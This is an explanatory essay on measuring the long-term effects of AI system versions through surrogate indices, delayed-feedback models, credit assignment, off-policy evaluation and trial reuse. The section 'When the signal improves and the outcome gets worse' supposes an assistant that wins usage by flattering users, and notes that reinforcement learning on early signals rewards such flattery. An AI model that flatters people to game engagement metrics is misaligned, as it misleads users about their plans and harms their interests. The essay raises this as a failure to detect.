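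The surrogate method had the lowest bias every time. Using two weeks of data from the first experiment, it predicted an effect of 1.347 in week seven, and the true effect was 1.278. However, its mean squared error was higher than constant extrapolation's in five of the six comparisons, because each week's prediction error carries over into the next week's prediction. The paper's summary says the method cut bias by 59.8% without increasing mean squared error, but the claim about mean squared error doesn't fit the paper's own figures.

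Lower bias was still valuable in the second experiment, where the effect declined and WeChat eventually dropped the feature. The surrogate method detected the decline, while constant extrapolation missed it. But the main results for this experiment use at least eight weeks of data, and the decline began only after about eight weeks, with no clear downward trend in the first seven. A company that replaces its model after six weeks would do so before the decline could be detected.

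The study also predicted searching from earlier searching, which is easier than predicting a default from a conversation.

### Versions with no history

Every new version of an AI system is an untried treatment, and the surrogate index looks most useful here because the historical data need not include the new version. If a missed payment predicts the same later outcomes whichever chatbot gave the advice, the bank can learn that relationship from customers of five retired versions and apply it to the sixth within weeks.

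*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) identifies a flaw in predicting late outcomes directly from an index of early signals. People in historical data usually received several treatments in sequence, and early treatments often led to later ones. The index therefore attributes benefits from later treatments to the early signal.

An index that predicts total gains from early ones can overstate an AI tutor's effect. Suppose each point a pupil gains this month leads to another half point next month, for a total of 1.5. The school also gives extra lessons to pupils who are improving, and these add 0.4 points next month for every point gained now. In the school's records, each early point is therefore associated with a total gain of 1.9 points. If a new tutor raises this month's scores by ten points, an index based on those records predicts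 a total gain of 19, although the tutor's own contribution is 15.

Battocchi and colleagues correct this before they fit the index. They estimate the effect of the later treatment among people who were in the same state just before it, and subtract that effect from the outcome. In the example, this removes the 0.4 and leaves 1.5. With more periods, they work backwards, removing the effect of the last treatment first. The adjusted index predicts what would happen if nobody received further treatment. Analysts can apply it to a new tutor that raises early scores by a different amount.

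The correction assumes that the new tutor differs from the old ones only in how much it changes the early scores, while gains fade at the same rate and each remaining point is worth the same. Battocchi and colleagues recommend refitting the model periodically in case these relationships drift. The correction also requires records of the later treatments and of whatever influenced who got them. For an AI product, the later treatments include later versions of the product itself, so a company that logged only an alias can't make the correction properly.

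### Outcomes that are still on their way

Sometimes part of the real outcome arrives early, so no substitute is needed. Advertisers see this with *conversions*, the purchases or other actions they hope will follow a click. According to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022), over 58.7% of conversions in one dataset from the advertising company Criteo came on the first day, and the rest were spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days for complete results leaves the prediction model badly out of date, but counting everyone who hasn't yet bought as a non-buyer makes the advertisement look worse than it is.

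Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) offers a way between the two, by modelling the delay as well as the purchase. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the details. Each click has a probability *p* of ever leading to a purchase. If it does, the delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1/λ. The probability of seeing no purchase by the time a click is *a* days old is

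1 − *p* + *p* × e^(−λ*a*)

The first part, 1 − *p*, covers people who will never buy, and the rest covers people who will buy later. If *p* is 10% and the average delay is ten days, only 3.9% of clicks will have led to a purchase after five days. A person who hasn't bought by then still has a 6.3% chance of doing so. By day 30 the chance falls to about 0.6%, and the model can treat the click as a failure. Fitting the model estimates *p* and λ together, and both depend on the user and the advertisement.

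The same reasoning can fill gaps in the bank's table of vintages. By month nine, the March vintage's default rate had reached 2.1%, or 62% of its twelve-month rate of 3.4%. If June's defaults follow the same pattern, its rate of 2.8% at nine months will rise to about 4.5% at twelve. September's rate at six months was 0.9%, the same as March's, so its projected twelve-month rate is also 3.4%.

These estimates assume that defaults arrive on the same schedule in every vintage. If the September chatbot recommended longer loans with smaller payments, its customers might default later. If only 18% of their first-year defaults come in the first six months, a default rate of 0.9% at six months means 5% by the end of the year. The bank can't tell from the six-month figure alone whether the first-year rate will be 3.4% or 5%.

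A delay model also has to match how the delays are distributed. An exponential distribution with 58.7% of conversions on day one would have 97% of them by day four, which doesn't fit a dataset where the rest come in over weeks. Safari and colleagues also use the Weibull distribution, which is more flexible. Loans need a different distribution, because a default can't appear until the borrower is 90 days behind. Any delay model needs some outcomes to have arrived, so it can't help with a harm that first appears in month ten.

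### When the signal improves and the outcome gets worse

Suppose a company wants its assistant to benefit people over a year and uses first-month usage as a surrogate for that benefit. In past data, each extra point of usage went with 0.4 extra points of benefit, because people mostly came back when the assistant had solved their problem. In a randomised experiment, a new version raises usage by 10 points. The predicted gain in benefit is therefore 10 × 0.4 = 4 points.

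But the new version raised use by flattering people. They return because it tells them their plans are brilliant, even when the plans are bad. For this version the slope is −0.1, so the true effect is 10 × −0.1 = −1. The experiment measured the increase in use correctly, so running it with ten times as many users would not fix the prediction. It would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate of +4.

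Athey and colleagues describe a similar failure in advertising. Clicks correlate with purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled survivors whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug, and randomly assigned them to either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

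The surrogate had improved in every patient the trial enrolled. The usual explanation for the deaths is that the drugs could trigger fatal heart rhythms, a risk that counting extra beats did not reveal. In the error formula, the heart drugs had a large harmful effect *d* that bypassed the surrogate, whereas the flattering assistant fails because the slope changed. Doctors had a plausible mechanism and a strong correlation, and only a trial that counted deaths showed they were wrong.

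### How defenders of early signals reply

Defenders can point out that such reversals are uncommon, at least on online platforms. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Most of Sigerson and colleagues' participants did not consider reversals a prevalent concern. Participants often found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the metric they wanted to predict.

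This is good evidence about ordinary changes to streaming services and social networks, but weaker evidence about AI advice. Two months is short, and the outcomes were mostly measures of business success, such as whether people kept using the product. Participants named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content, the category closest to flattery. Facebook turned off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Participants also warned that simple surrogates can fail for rare events and for new or radically changed products, and both conditions apply to a loan default after advice from a new kind of chatbot.

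The defenders' first remedy is to use several surrogates. The company with the flattering assistant could also record how many tasks people completed. Past data might then show that a point of use is worth 0.1 on its own and a point of task completion is worth 0.5. Use had seemed to be worth 0.4 only because each point of use came with 0.6 points of completion. If the flattering version raises use by 10 points and lowers completion by 4, an index combining the two correctly gives 10 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.

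This works only if someone thought to measure task completion. Adding dozens of measurements makes it more likely that one of them catches the problem, but Sigerson and colleagues found that people lose trust in elaborate indices when nobody can explain why they changed. More measurements also don't necessarily remove hidden common causes, for which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a statistical correction. Sigerson and colleagues' participants preferred to check past experiments to see whether the changes that raised use also raised the later outcome.

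That requires at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates, and chance differences between groups can still mislead analysts. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both its early use and its later benefit will look high. Analysts can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring use in one half and benefit in the other.

The second remedy is to keep checking predictions against the outcomes that eventually occur. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with customers' revenue over 18 months. After the first month, its index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on the revenue that eventually came in. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. For the bank, checking means following its randomised groups for the full year after a version retires and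 comparing the result with the early prediction. Sigerson and colleagues concluded that a company can't validate an index without running some long experiments, so early signals reduce but don't eliminate the need to wait.

Such checks are weakest for harmful versions. Companies usually stop an experiment early when a change is obviously bad, so the experiments that run long enough to test an index mostly involve changes that looked good. An index can therefore have an excellent record without having been tested on many harmful changes. That record also applies only to changes similar to those tested. Workshop participants generally agreed that an index learned from notification experiments could be very misleading about ranking changes. Trials that follow chatbot users for several weeks can supply early measurements, but someone still has to work out how those measurements relate to outcomes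 a year later.

The last remedy is to avoid training a system on the surrogate that will be used to judge it. One workshop participant described a team that finds that activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending users a notification every seven days. Day-seven activity rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 activity as it did before. The same can happen faster if a developer uses an early signal as the reward in reinforcement learning, because training will reinforce any behaviour that raises the signal, including flattery. Choosing the best of 20 candidate versions by first-month use is a milder version of this mistake.

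A company that builds its own models can keep some measurements out of training and use them only for evaluation. A bank that rents its model has less control, because it may not know which signals the developer trained on. If the developer rewarded the model for satisfied customers, the bank should be wary of using customer satisfaction to predict who will repay.

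## Crediting delayed outcomes to single actions in reinforcement learning

When the bank replaces its chatbot, the new version will still recommend five-year loans to some customers, as the old one did. If the bank recorded who received that recommendation, last year's defaults are evidence about the recommendation as well as the version that made it. The bank can then pool cases from several versions, each of which may have advised too few borrowers to be judged on its own. If the bank learns that five-year loans raised defaults, it can still use that finding after the old version is gone, by checking how often the new one recommends them.

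This only works if a recommendation has much the same effect whichever version of the chatbot makes it. The bank also has to work out which of the chatbot's many actions contributed to a default. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the *credit assignment problem*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky.

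### Rewards, returns and discounting

In reinforcement learning, a program called an *agent* observes the state of its environment, takes an *action*, and may receive a *reward*, a number that measures success. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards. For the bank, an episode could be one borrower's first year, with a reward of −1 for a default and 0 otherwise.

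The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, usually with less weight on later ones:

return = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

For each step of delay, a reward's weight is multiplied by the *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.99^500, or 0.66%, of its weight. When each step is a message, a heavy user might reach 500 steps in a few weeks, and any harm after that would hardly count. When each step is a month, a default after a year keeps 89% of its weight. Anyone evaluating late harms should therefore check what a step represents and keep γ at or close to 1. The examples below use γ = 1.

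### Three ways to divide the blame for a default

Suppose the chatbot makes two random choices for each customer. It recommends a five-year or a three-year loan with equal probability, then ends with a long or a short farewell. Within a year, 6% of borrowers who were recommended the five-year loan default, compared with 2% of the others, so the overall rate is 4%. The length of the farewell has no effect on defaults.

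One borrower gets the five-year recommendation and a long farewell, loses their job in month eight and defaults in month twelve. The predicted risk of default starts at 4%, rises to 6% with the recommendation, stays there after the farewell, jumps to 30% with the job loss and reaches 100% with the default.

*Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduced *temporal-difference learning*, a method that learns from the differences between successive predictions. The job loss raises the predicted risk by 24 points, so the system can start learning from this case four months before the default. An *eligibility trace* determines how much each earlier action's estimate changes. It starts at 1 when the agent acts and is multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

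With λ at 0.9 and one step per month after the conversation, the farewell's trace has fallen to 0.9^12, or 0.28, by the time of the default. The recommendation came one step earlier, so its trace is 0.25. The default raises the predicted risk by 70 points. At a learning rate of 1%, this raises the estimated risk after a long farewell by 0.20 points and after a five-year recommendation by 0.18.

The harmless farewell gets more blame because it came later. This error averages out over many borrowers, since defaults are just as common after short farewells, but it slows learning. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) criticises the method for using time as its only measure of relevance. That is a particular problem for delayed harms, which may result from one of the first actions.

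In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct a biased estimate grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. They instead move the reward to the steps where the outcome became more or less likely. They train a neural network to predict the return as an episode unfolds, and credit each step with the change in the prediction. In the example, the recommendation gets −0.02, the farewell 0, the job loss −0.24 and the default −0.70. Together with the −0.04 predicted at the start, these add up to the original reward of −1. Moving the reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every episode's total stays the same.

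On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning with traces. Once the bank has trained the network, it can score a new recommendation immediately. But the network learns only from completed episodes, so if the outcome takes a year to appear, the training cases come from versions at least a year old. Like a surrogate index, it may misjudge today's version because the link between early events and defaults may have changed.

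Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and compares two probabilities. One is π, the probability that the policy takes the action. The other, *h*, is the probability that it took the action, given the outcome that followed. The chatbot recommends five-year loans to 50% of customers, but 75% of those who default had that recommendation, because defaults are three times as common among them. The recommendation's share of the credit is

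1 − π/*h* = 1 − 0.50/0.75 = 1/3

Half of those who default had a long farewell, the same as among all customers, so the farewell's share of the blame is 1 − 0.50/0.50 = 0. The five-year recommendation's average blame across everyone who received it is 6% × 1/3, or 2 percentage points, which matches RUDDER's figure. Both methods compare the recommendation with the chatbot's usual mix of advice. Neither can show whether this particular borrower would have repaid a three-year loan.

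Researchers now use hindsight methods to train language-model agents. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the model itself reassess each step once the result was known. Success rates were 7.7% higher on a simulated shopping site and 13.8% higher on simulated household tasks than with GRPO, a common training method that doesn't assign credit step by step. These gains show that the credit was useful for training, but not that the model identified the true causes. Agents on these tasks also get their results when the task ends, rather than a year later.

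### Causes that the log leaves out

The chatbot in the example chose loans at random, but a real chatbot has reasons for its recommendations, and the log may not contain them. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, proves that a text log can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or harmed.

Here is a version of the proof for the bank. A hidden income check flags half of all customers. The chatbot recommends five-year loans to exactly those customers and three-year loans to the rest, and everyone repays. If the flagged customers could not have afforded the higher monthly payments on a three-year loan, while the others would have repaid either loan, then five-year loans raise repayment by 50 percentage points on average compared with three-year loans. If instead the flagged customers would have repaid either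 loan, while the others would have defaulted on a five-year one, then five-year loans lower repayment by 50 points. The log is identical in both cases, so collecting more of it would not help the bank tell them apart.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. The alternative is to go back to a step, change it and rerun the rest. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by drawing a new action from the same policy and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

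Engineers can replay a coding agent's work if they can restore its files and tools and still have the old model, which its developer may have shut down. The bank can't rerun a borrower's year, so to attribute defaults to particular recommendations, it has to randomise the recommendations in advance or record everything that influenced them.

### Learning while results are still coming in

The bank wants to choose better recommendations for new customers as well as explain past defaults. Researchers study this choice as a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of the one it picked. *Regret* is how much worse the learner does in total than if it had always picked the best option.

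Delay adds to regret because the learner has to keep choosing before it knows the results. For one broad class of problems, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) proves that regret grows no faster than

√(*nT* log(*KT*)) + *D*

Here *T* is the number of decisions, *K* the number of options, *n* the number of features that describe each option, and *D* the longest average delay among the options, measured in decisions. The delay adds a one-off loss, so the loss it adds per decision shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

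A chatbot that is soon replaced makes too few decisions for a regret bound that includes the delay to be useful. If the bank advises 100 customers a day, a one-year delay spans 36,500 decisions, but a version used for 60 days makes only 6,000. Even if every decision caused an avoidable default, regret would be 6,000, so a bound that includes 36,500 guarantees nothing. The bank can still learn over several years if it keeps the same options from version to version. Treating the delay as a one-off addition to regret also assumes stable conditions. According to *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), delay multiplies regret when results can change in arbitrary ways.

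Some companies see only totals, such as the number of complaints each month, and can't match them to particular actions. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) shows that a learner can still find out which actions work best if it knows roughly how long the delays are and how much they vary. It has to repeat one action until that action's results make up most of the total, which takes much longer than two months when the effects take a year to appear.

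The learner therefore has to act on incomplete results. Spotify faced this problem with new podcasts, which it wanted to judge by how much people listened over 60 days. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) used complete records of older shows to learn how the first days of listening relate to the full 60. For a new show, their system starts with a wide range of plausible 60-day averages and narrows it each day as listening data arrive. To make a recommendation, it randomly draws one plausible value for each show and picks the show with the highest value. A show with uncertain prospects sometimes gets a high draw, so the system keeps trying it even after a slow start.

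In a live randomised test, this approach outperformed one that did not use the partial results, and Spotify adopted it. A 60-day listening total builds up day by day, so it is easier to predict than a default. If early results don't help predict the final one, the method's guarantee is no better than that of a learner that waits for the final result.

Many teams instead train on a quick proxy and risk the surrogate paradox. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) comes from Thumbtack, an online marketplace that sends notifications and learns weeks later whether they led to a sale. In a simulation, the researchers built a proxy that had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome across users but ranked the possible messages in exactly the wrong order. A policy trained on this proxy did 50% worse than choosing messages at random. The researchers recommend comparing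 the average proxy and the average outcome for each action.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's log

In reinforcement learning terms, replacing the chatbot means replacing the policy. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. The basic method, *importance weighting*, multiplies each recorded outcome by

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

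Suppose the new chatbot would recommend five-year loans to 80% of customers instead of 50%. Each five-year case in the log gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each three-year case a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated default rate is

0.5 × 1.6 × 6% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2% = 5.2%

The bank can calculate this before the new version has advised anyone. It only has to assume that each recommendation affects customers as it did before, and that the old version made each recommendation the new one might make at least some of the time. If the old version never recommended ten-year loans, its log contains no evidence about them.

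An agent that takes many actions in an episode needs the product of all the ratios, because each action affects what happens next. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 100 steps, the weight is

1.1^100 ≈ 13,800

Weights average 1, so in a log of 10,000 episodes this one would normally count for more than all the others combined. If the ratio at each step were 0.9 instead, the weight would be about 0.00003 and the episode would hardly count.

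A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged episodes by the average squared weight to estimate how many episodes from the new policy would be equally informative. For a single loan recommendation, the average squared weight is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36, so the bank effectively loses about a quarter of its data. With ten independent choices like this one, the average is 1.36^10, or about 22, and 20,000 logged episodes are equivalent to about 920 from the new policy. With 100 choices, the bank would need more than 20 trillion logged episodes to match one from the new policy.

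### Estimators for long-term outcomes

One way to avoid multiplying ratios is to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses such weights and notes that they still become large where the new policy often goes and the old one rarely went. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) explains that efficient methods of this kind also require records of every state through which an action has its long-term effect. For a borrower, these would include savings, other debts and perhaps marriage. The paper belongs to a line of work that reduces the variance by considering only policies close to the current one. This approach suits a small change to the chatbot's instructions better than a switch to another developer's model.

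*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) splits the expected long-term outcome into a part that early results predict and a part that depends on the action itself. It weights the first part by how likely each early result is under the new policy compared with the policy that produced the data. These weights vary less than weights based on actions, because very different actions can lead to the same early result.

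Suppose 6% of five-year borrowers and 10% of three-year borrowers miss an early payment. The old chatbot's rate is 8% and the new one's would be 6.8%, so the weights are 0.85 for borrowers who miss a payment and 1.01 for those who don't, instead of 1.6 and 0.4. Taken alone, this first part of the estimate suggests that the new chatbot is safer. The second part, which Saito and colleagues estimate by regression, has to capture the later defaults that come with longer loans. A surrogate index leaves out this second part. Their method predicted long-term results more accurately than the existing practical alternatives on data from a music streaming service's experiments, but its accuracy depends on how well the regression captures the action's own effect.

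Loans that haven't completed their year need another correction. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) gives extra weight to fully observed cases so that they also represent similar cases that aren't fully observed. If the bank has followed only half the loans of a certain kind for a full year, each loan in that half counts twice. Like a delay model, this method can't help with a period that no loan has yet reached.

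Language-model agents are even harder to evaluate because their actions are text. *The Replay Gap* (2026) notes that an old model gives almost no probability to most of the exact messages a new one would write, so the log barely covers the new model's actions. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, using four sets of tasks that included web shopping and multi-step question answering. The ratios between the new and old agents' probabilities for whole episodes spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

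Liu and colleagues then checked how well several methods ranked agents whose real performance they knew. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. Ordinary importance weighting averaged −0.61 over six comparisons. *Doubly robust* estimation, which combines weighting with a model of outcomes and is correct if either part is, averaged −0.15. Their own method, which trains a model of the environment on the old logs and runs the new agent in it, averaged +0.82.

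This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the agents were copies of a few originals, with the copies set to take random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Successive chatbot versions probably differ much less. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five agents each, and in one the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to +1.00. The bank also couldn't learn from a ranking whether a new version raises defaults by one percentage point or five.

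### What deployed assistants usually lack

Importance weighting requires a record of how likely the old policy was to take each action, which most deployed assistants don't keep. Liu and colleagues gave the older methods these probabilities in their test. They note that the probabilities are unavailable in realistic deployments because of closed APIs, deleted models and hidden tokenizers. A bank that rents its model may never see the probabilities, and can't calculate them after the developer shuts the model down.

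*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coach whose action probabilities were not recorded. The analysts estimated them afterwards from 23 sessions, looking at which tool and style the coach chose in each turn rather than its exact words. For the choice of tool, the estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true probability was 20% and the estimate was 36%, a weight that divides by the probability would be little more than half what it should be. The analysts evaluated each turn separately and did not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value.

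The bank can avoid this problem by making the important choice outside the language model. Where both loans suit a customer, a short program could pick one at random, record the 50% probability and have the chatbot explain the recommendation. The bank should do this only where it doesn't know which loan is better for the customer. The design also limits how many options the bank can test. As Lee and colleagues point out, if the customers in a log are split equally among *K* options, a policy that always picks one option for a given customer matches the logged choice in only about 1/*K* of cases.

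Large consumer assistants have plenty of episodes, but a single bank may not. Reliably detecting a difference as large as 6% versus 2% would take about 370 borrowers for each recommendation, far fewer than the 8,100 per group needed to distinguish 6% from 5% in a holdback. Pooling data across versions helps reach such numbers if each version logged its recommendations in the same way.

The outcome also has to be traceable to the episode. The bank can match a default to a conversation because it holds both records. The developer of a general-purpose assistant could record the probability of every word, but if a user takes out a loan on the assistant's advice, the developer will usually not learn whether they repaid it. To combine these records, the bank and the developer would have to agree on a shared case number before the first conversation and keep their logs for at least a year after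 the version is withdrawn.

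## Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A bank that wants to judge a new chatbot from an old one's records usually lacks the probabilities that importance weighting requires. Many medical AI systems are easier to compare across versions because they only flag whether a patient is high-risk. A hospital that replaces such a model can run the new one on patients from an earlier trial and see whose flag would have changed. Patients whose flags stay the same would probably have had the same treatment and result, so their results in the old trial are also evidence about the new model.

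In statistics, *transport* means applying an effect measured for one version or population to another, under stated assumptions. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, explain why AI risk models suit transport better than most treatments do. A risk model affects patients only through the decisions people make with it, and researchers can calculate what it would have predicted for people in a finished trial, whereas they can't calculate how a new drug would have affected those people.

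### A range from agreement alone

Suppose a hospital once ran a randomised trial in which 62% of patients recovered with ordinary care. Its new model gives the same output as the trialled model for 85% of patients, and with the trialled model those patients recovered 70% of the time. Assume that equal outputs give equal outcomes. The hospital has no evidence about the other 15%, so anywhere from none to all of them might recover. The new model's recovery rate must then lie between

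0.85 × 70% = 59.5% and 59.5% + 15% = 74.5%

The hospital can't tell whether the new model beats ordinary care, because ordinary care's 62% recovery rate falls inside this range. If the models agreed on 95% of patients, and 70% of those patients recovered, the range would be 66.5% to 71.5%, and the new model would be better even in the worst case. The width of the range always equals the share of patients on whom the models disagree, so a larger trial would not have narrowed it. A larger trial would still reduce chance variation. With 1,000 patients in each group, the 4.5-point difference between 66.5% and 62% is only 2.1 standard errors.

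The method works badly for rare outcomes. Suppose a bank's old and new chatbots recommend the same loan to 90% of customers, and 3% of those customers default. The default rate among all customers using the new chatbot could be anything from 2.7% to 12.7%. To show that this rate is lower than the 5% rate among customers given a leaflet, the bank would need the two chatbots to agree on about 98% of customers.

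High overall agreement can also be misleading. Nercessian and colleagues took the 5% of patients whom a new model rated most at risk and counted how many were also in an older model's top 5%. Across breast cancer, heart disease and sepsis, the overlap ranged from 2.5% to 64.8%. The lowest figure came from comparing a cancer-risk model with one trained to assess breast density, while models trained to predict the same thing overlapped by at least 46.6%. At 46.6% overlap, the two models agree on 94.7% of all patients, mostly because neither flags them. The remaining disagreement leaves a range 5.3 points wide for the overall recovery rate, which is more than the 5 points by which flagging 5% of patients could change it.

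Nercessian and colleagues therefore study the effect among flagged patients. Their design, BRIDGE, reuses results from patients whom both models flag and recruits mainly those whom only the new model flags. In simulated breast-cancer screening studies, it cut enrolment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million. But the new patients need as much follow-up as the old ones did, so late outcomes don't arrive any sooner.

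Reusing the old results is valid only if both trials have similar patients, measure outcomes in the same way and offer the same treatment after a flag. Clinicians must also be equally likely to follow either model, which is a strong assumption when they know one is better.

### Allowing for trust

Doctors who have seen many false alarms start to ignore them, so an alert from a poor model may help a patient less than the same alert from a good one. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out what a single trial can establish about an untested model when an alert's effect depends on how much doctors trust the model.

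Each model is assumed to be deterministic, so the same patient always gets the same output. This leaves gaps in the evidence. For example, if the trialled model raised alerts above a risk score of 60 and the new one raises them above 40, nobody in the trial with a score between 40 and 60 received an alert.

In their framework, a model can affect outcomes only through its output and its measured performance, such as accuracy or false-alarm rate. They assume that for a given patient and output, a better-performing model never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume there is a *neutral action*, such as raising no alert, after which doctors behave as if there were no model. The outcome must also have a known minimum and maximum.

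For each patient, the analyst looks for a model in the trial that gave the same output as the new one. If the two models perform equally well, the trial's outcomes apply directly to the new model. Outcomes under a worse model set a lower limit on the new model's outcomes, and outcomes under a better model set an upper limit. If the new model raises no alert, the analyst can use outcomes from any patients who had no alert, including the control group. If nobody in the trial received the new model's output, the limits are the worst and best possible outcomes.

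Here is the hospital's 85% example again, with invented details:

| Patients per 100 | Trialled model | New model | Recovery rate in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | no alert | no alert | 75% |
| 25 | alert | alert | 58% |
| 10 | alert | no alert | 50% in the control group |
| 5 | no alert | alert | unknown with an alert |

The first two rows contribute 45 and 14.5 recoveries, which add up to the earlier 59.5. The third row adds 5 more, based on how the control group shows those patients fare without an alert. If trust made no difference, only the outcomes of the last five patients would be uncertain, and the range would shrink to between 64.5% and 69.5%.

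With trust included, the range depends on which model performs better. If the new model does, 58% is only a lower limit for patients who get an alert from both models, and the range becomes 64.5% to 80%, so the new model still beats ordinary care. If the new model performs worse, 58% is an upper limit for those patients, and the range becomes 50% to 69.5%, so the hospital can't tell whether the new model beats ordinary care. Chen and Oberst prove that such ranges are as narrow as their assumptions allow.

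Their main advice is to include several models in the trial, which covers more combinations of patient and output and lets researchers test the assumptions. Where two models gave the same output, patients of the better model should do at least as well as patients of the other. If they do worse, the trust assumption is false. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because a later model might still violate it. A model that alerts for everyone would cover every case, but doctors would soon ignore it, so researchers would learn little from it about a good model's alerts.

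A simulation in the paper shows the benefit. One trialled model alerts for one type of patient, and another alerts for two other types. A new model that alerts for all three types has never been in a trial, but each of its alerts has, so the trial data indicate a higher survival rate than with either trialled model. By the paper's formulas, a second new model is more accurate, being right about 62.5% of patients compared with 47.5% for the first new model, but only 48% of its patients survive, compared with 71%. Many of its correct alerts are for obvious cases that doctors were already watching. Better accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to approve an update, though the simulation doesn't show how often accuracy misleads, because Chen and Oberst chose the numbers to produce this result.

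### Using whether the prediction was right

A better model is most valuable when it catches cases that its predecessor missed, but the old trial has no evidence about those cases. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) extend the method to these cases. Their extension uses the true diagnosis, if doctors established it later, and assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.

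Five patients in the table would get an alert only from the new model. Suppose four had the disease and one didn't, and that without an alert, patients like the four recovered 40% of the time and patients like the fifth 90%. A correct alert shouldn't harm the four, so on average at least 1.6 of them should recover. A false alarm shouldn't help the fifth, so that patient's chance of recovery should be at most 90%. The expected number of recoveries among the five is then between 1.6 and 4.9, compared with the earlier range of 0 to 5.

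Zhang and colleagues also revise the trust assumption. Chen and Oberst had assumed that better performance always helps for a given output, but Zhang and colleagues think this is probably false outside a narrow range of settings. More trust helps when the prediction is right but does harm when it's wrong, because doctors are more likely to act on the mistake. The extension also lets trust vary between groups of patients, since doctors may learn that a model is reliable for some and poor for others.

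The researchers tested the extension on records from an experiment in which judges setting bail saw risk scores for defendants. They simulated how judges and defendants would respond to alerts, and measured the outcome with a score from 0 to 1 that was higher if defendants appeared in court and lower if judges required bail. The trialled model raised alerts for 28.1% of defendants. For a new model that raised alerts for 80.2%, the earlier method gave a range 0.70 wide, while the extension gave one 0.33 wide, from 0.43 to 0.76. For a retrained model that raised alerts for 45.6%, the widths were 0.36 and 0.12. The true value lay inside the extension's range both times. These improvements are large, but the behaviour was simulated using the researchers' own rules, and a range 0.33 wide would still be too wide for most decisions.

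The method also works without a trial if good records exist from before any AI system was in use, because those records can serve as a control group without alerts. The range widens as the new model raises more alerts.

The main limitation is that someone must know the correct prediction for every person in the trial, and the system's prediction must not have affected which answer is correct. A diagnosis made later can meet both conditions, but a bank's loan advice can't, because the advice may itself cause the default and leave no fixed answer to check it against.

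### Repeating small trials

Another way to keep up with new versions is to run a short randomised trial every few months. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) describe one such trial of Medly, an AI tutor for pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16. Teachers ran the trial in their own schools, and a platform randomly assigned each pupil to use Medly or to revise the same topic by other means. Both groups were meant to revise for about 30 minutes a week for four weeks.

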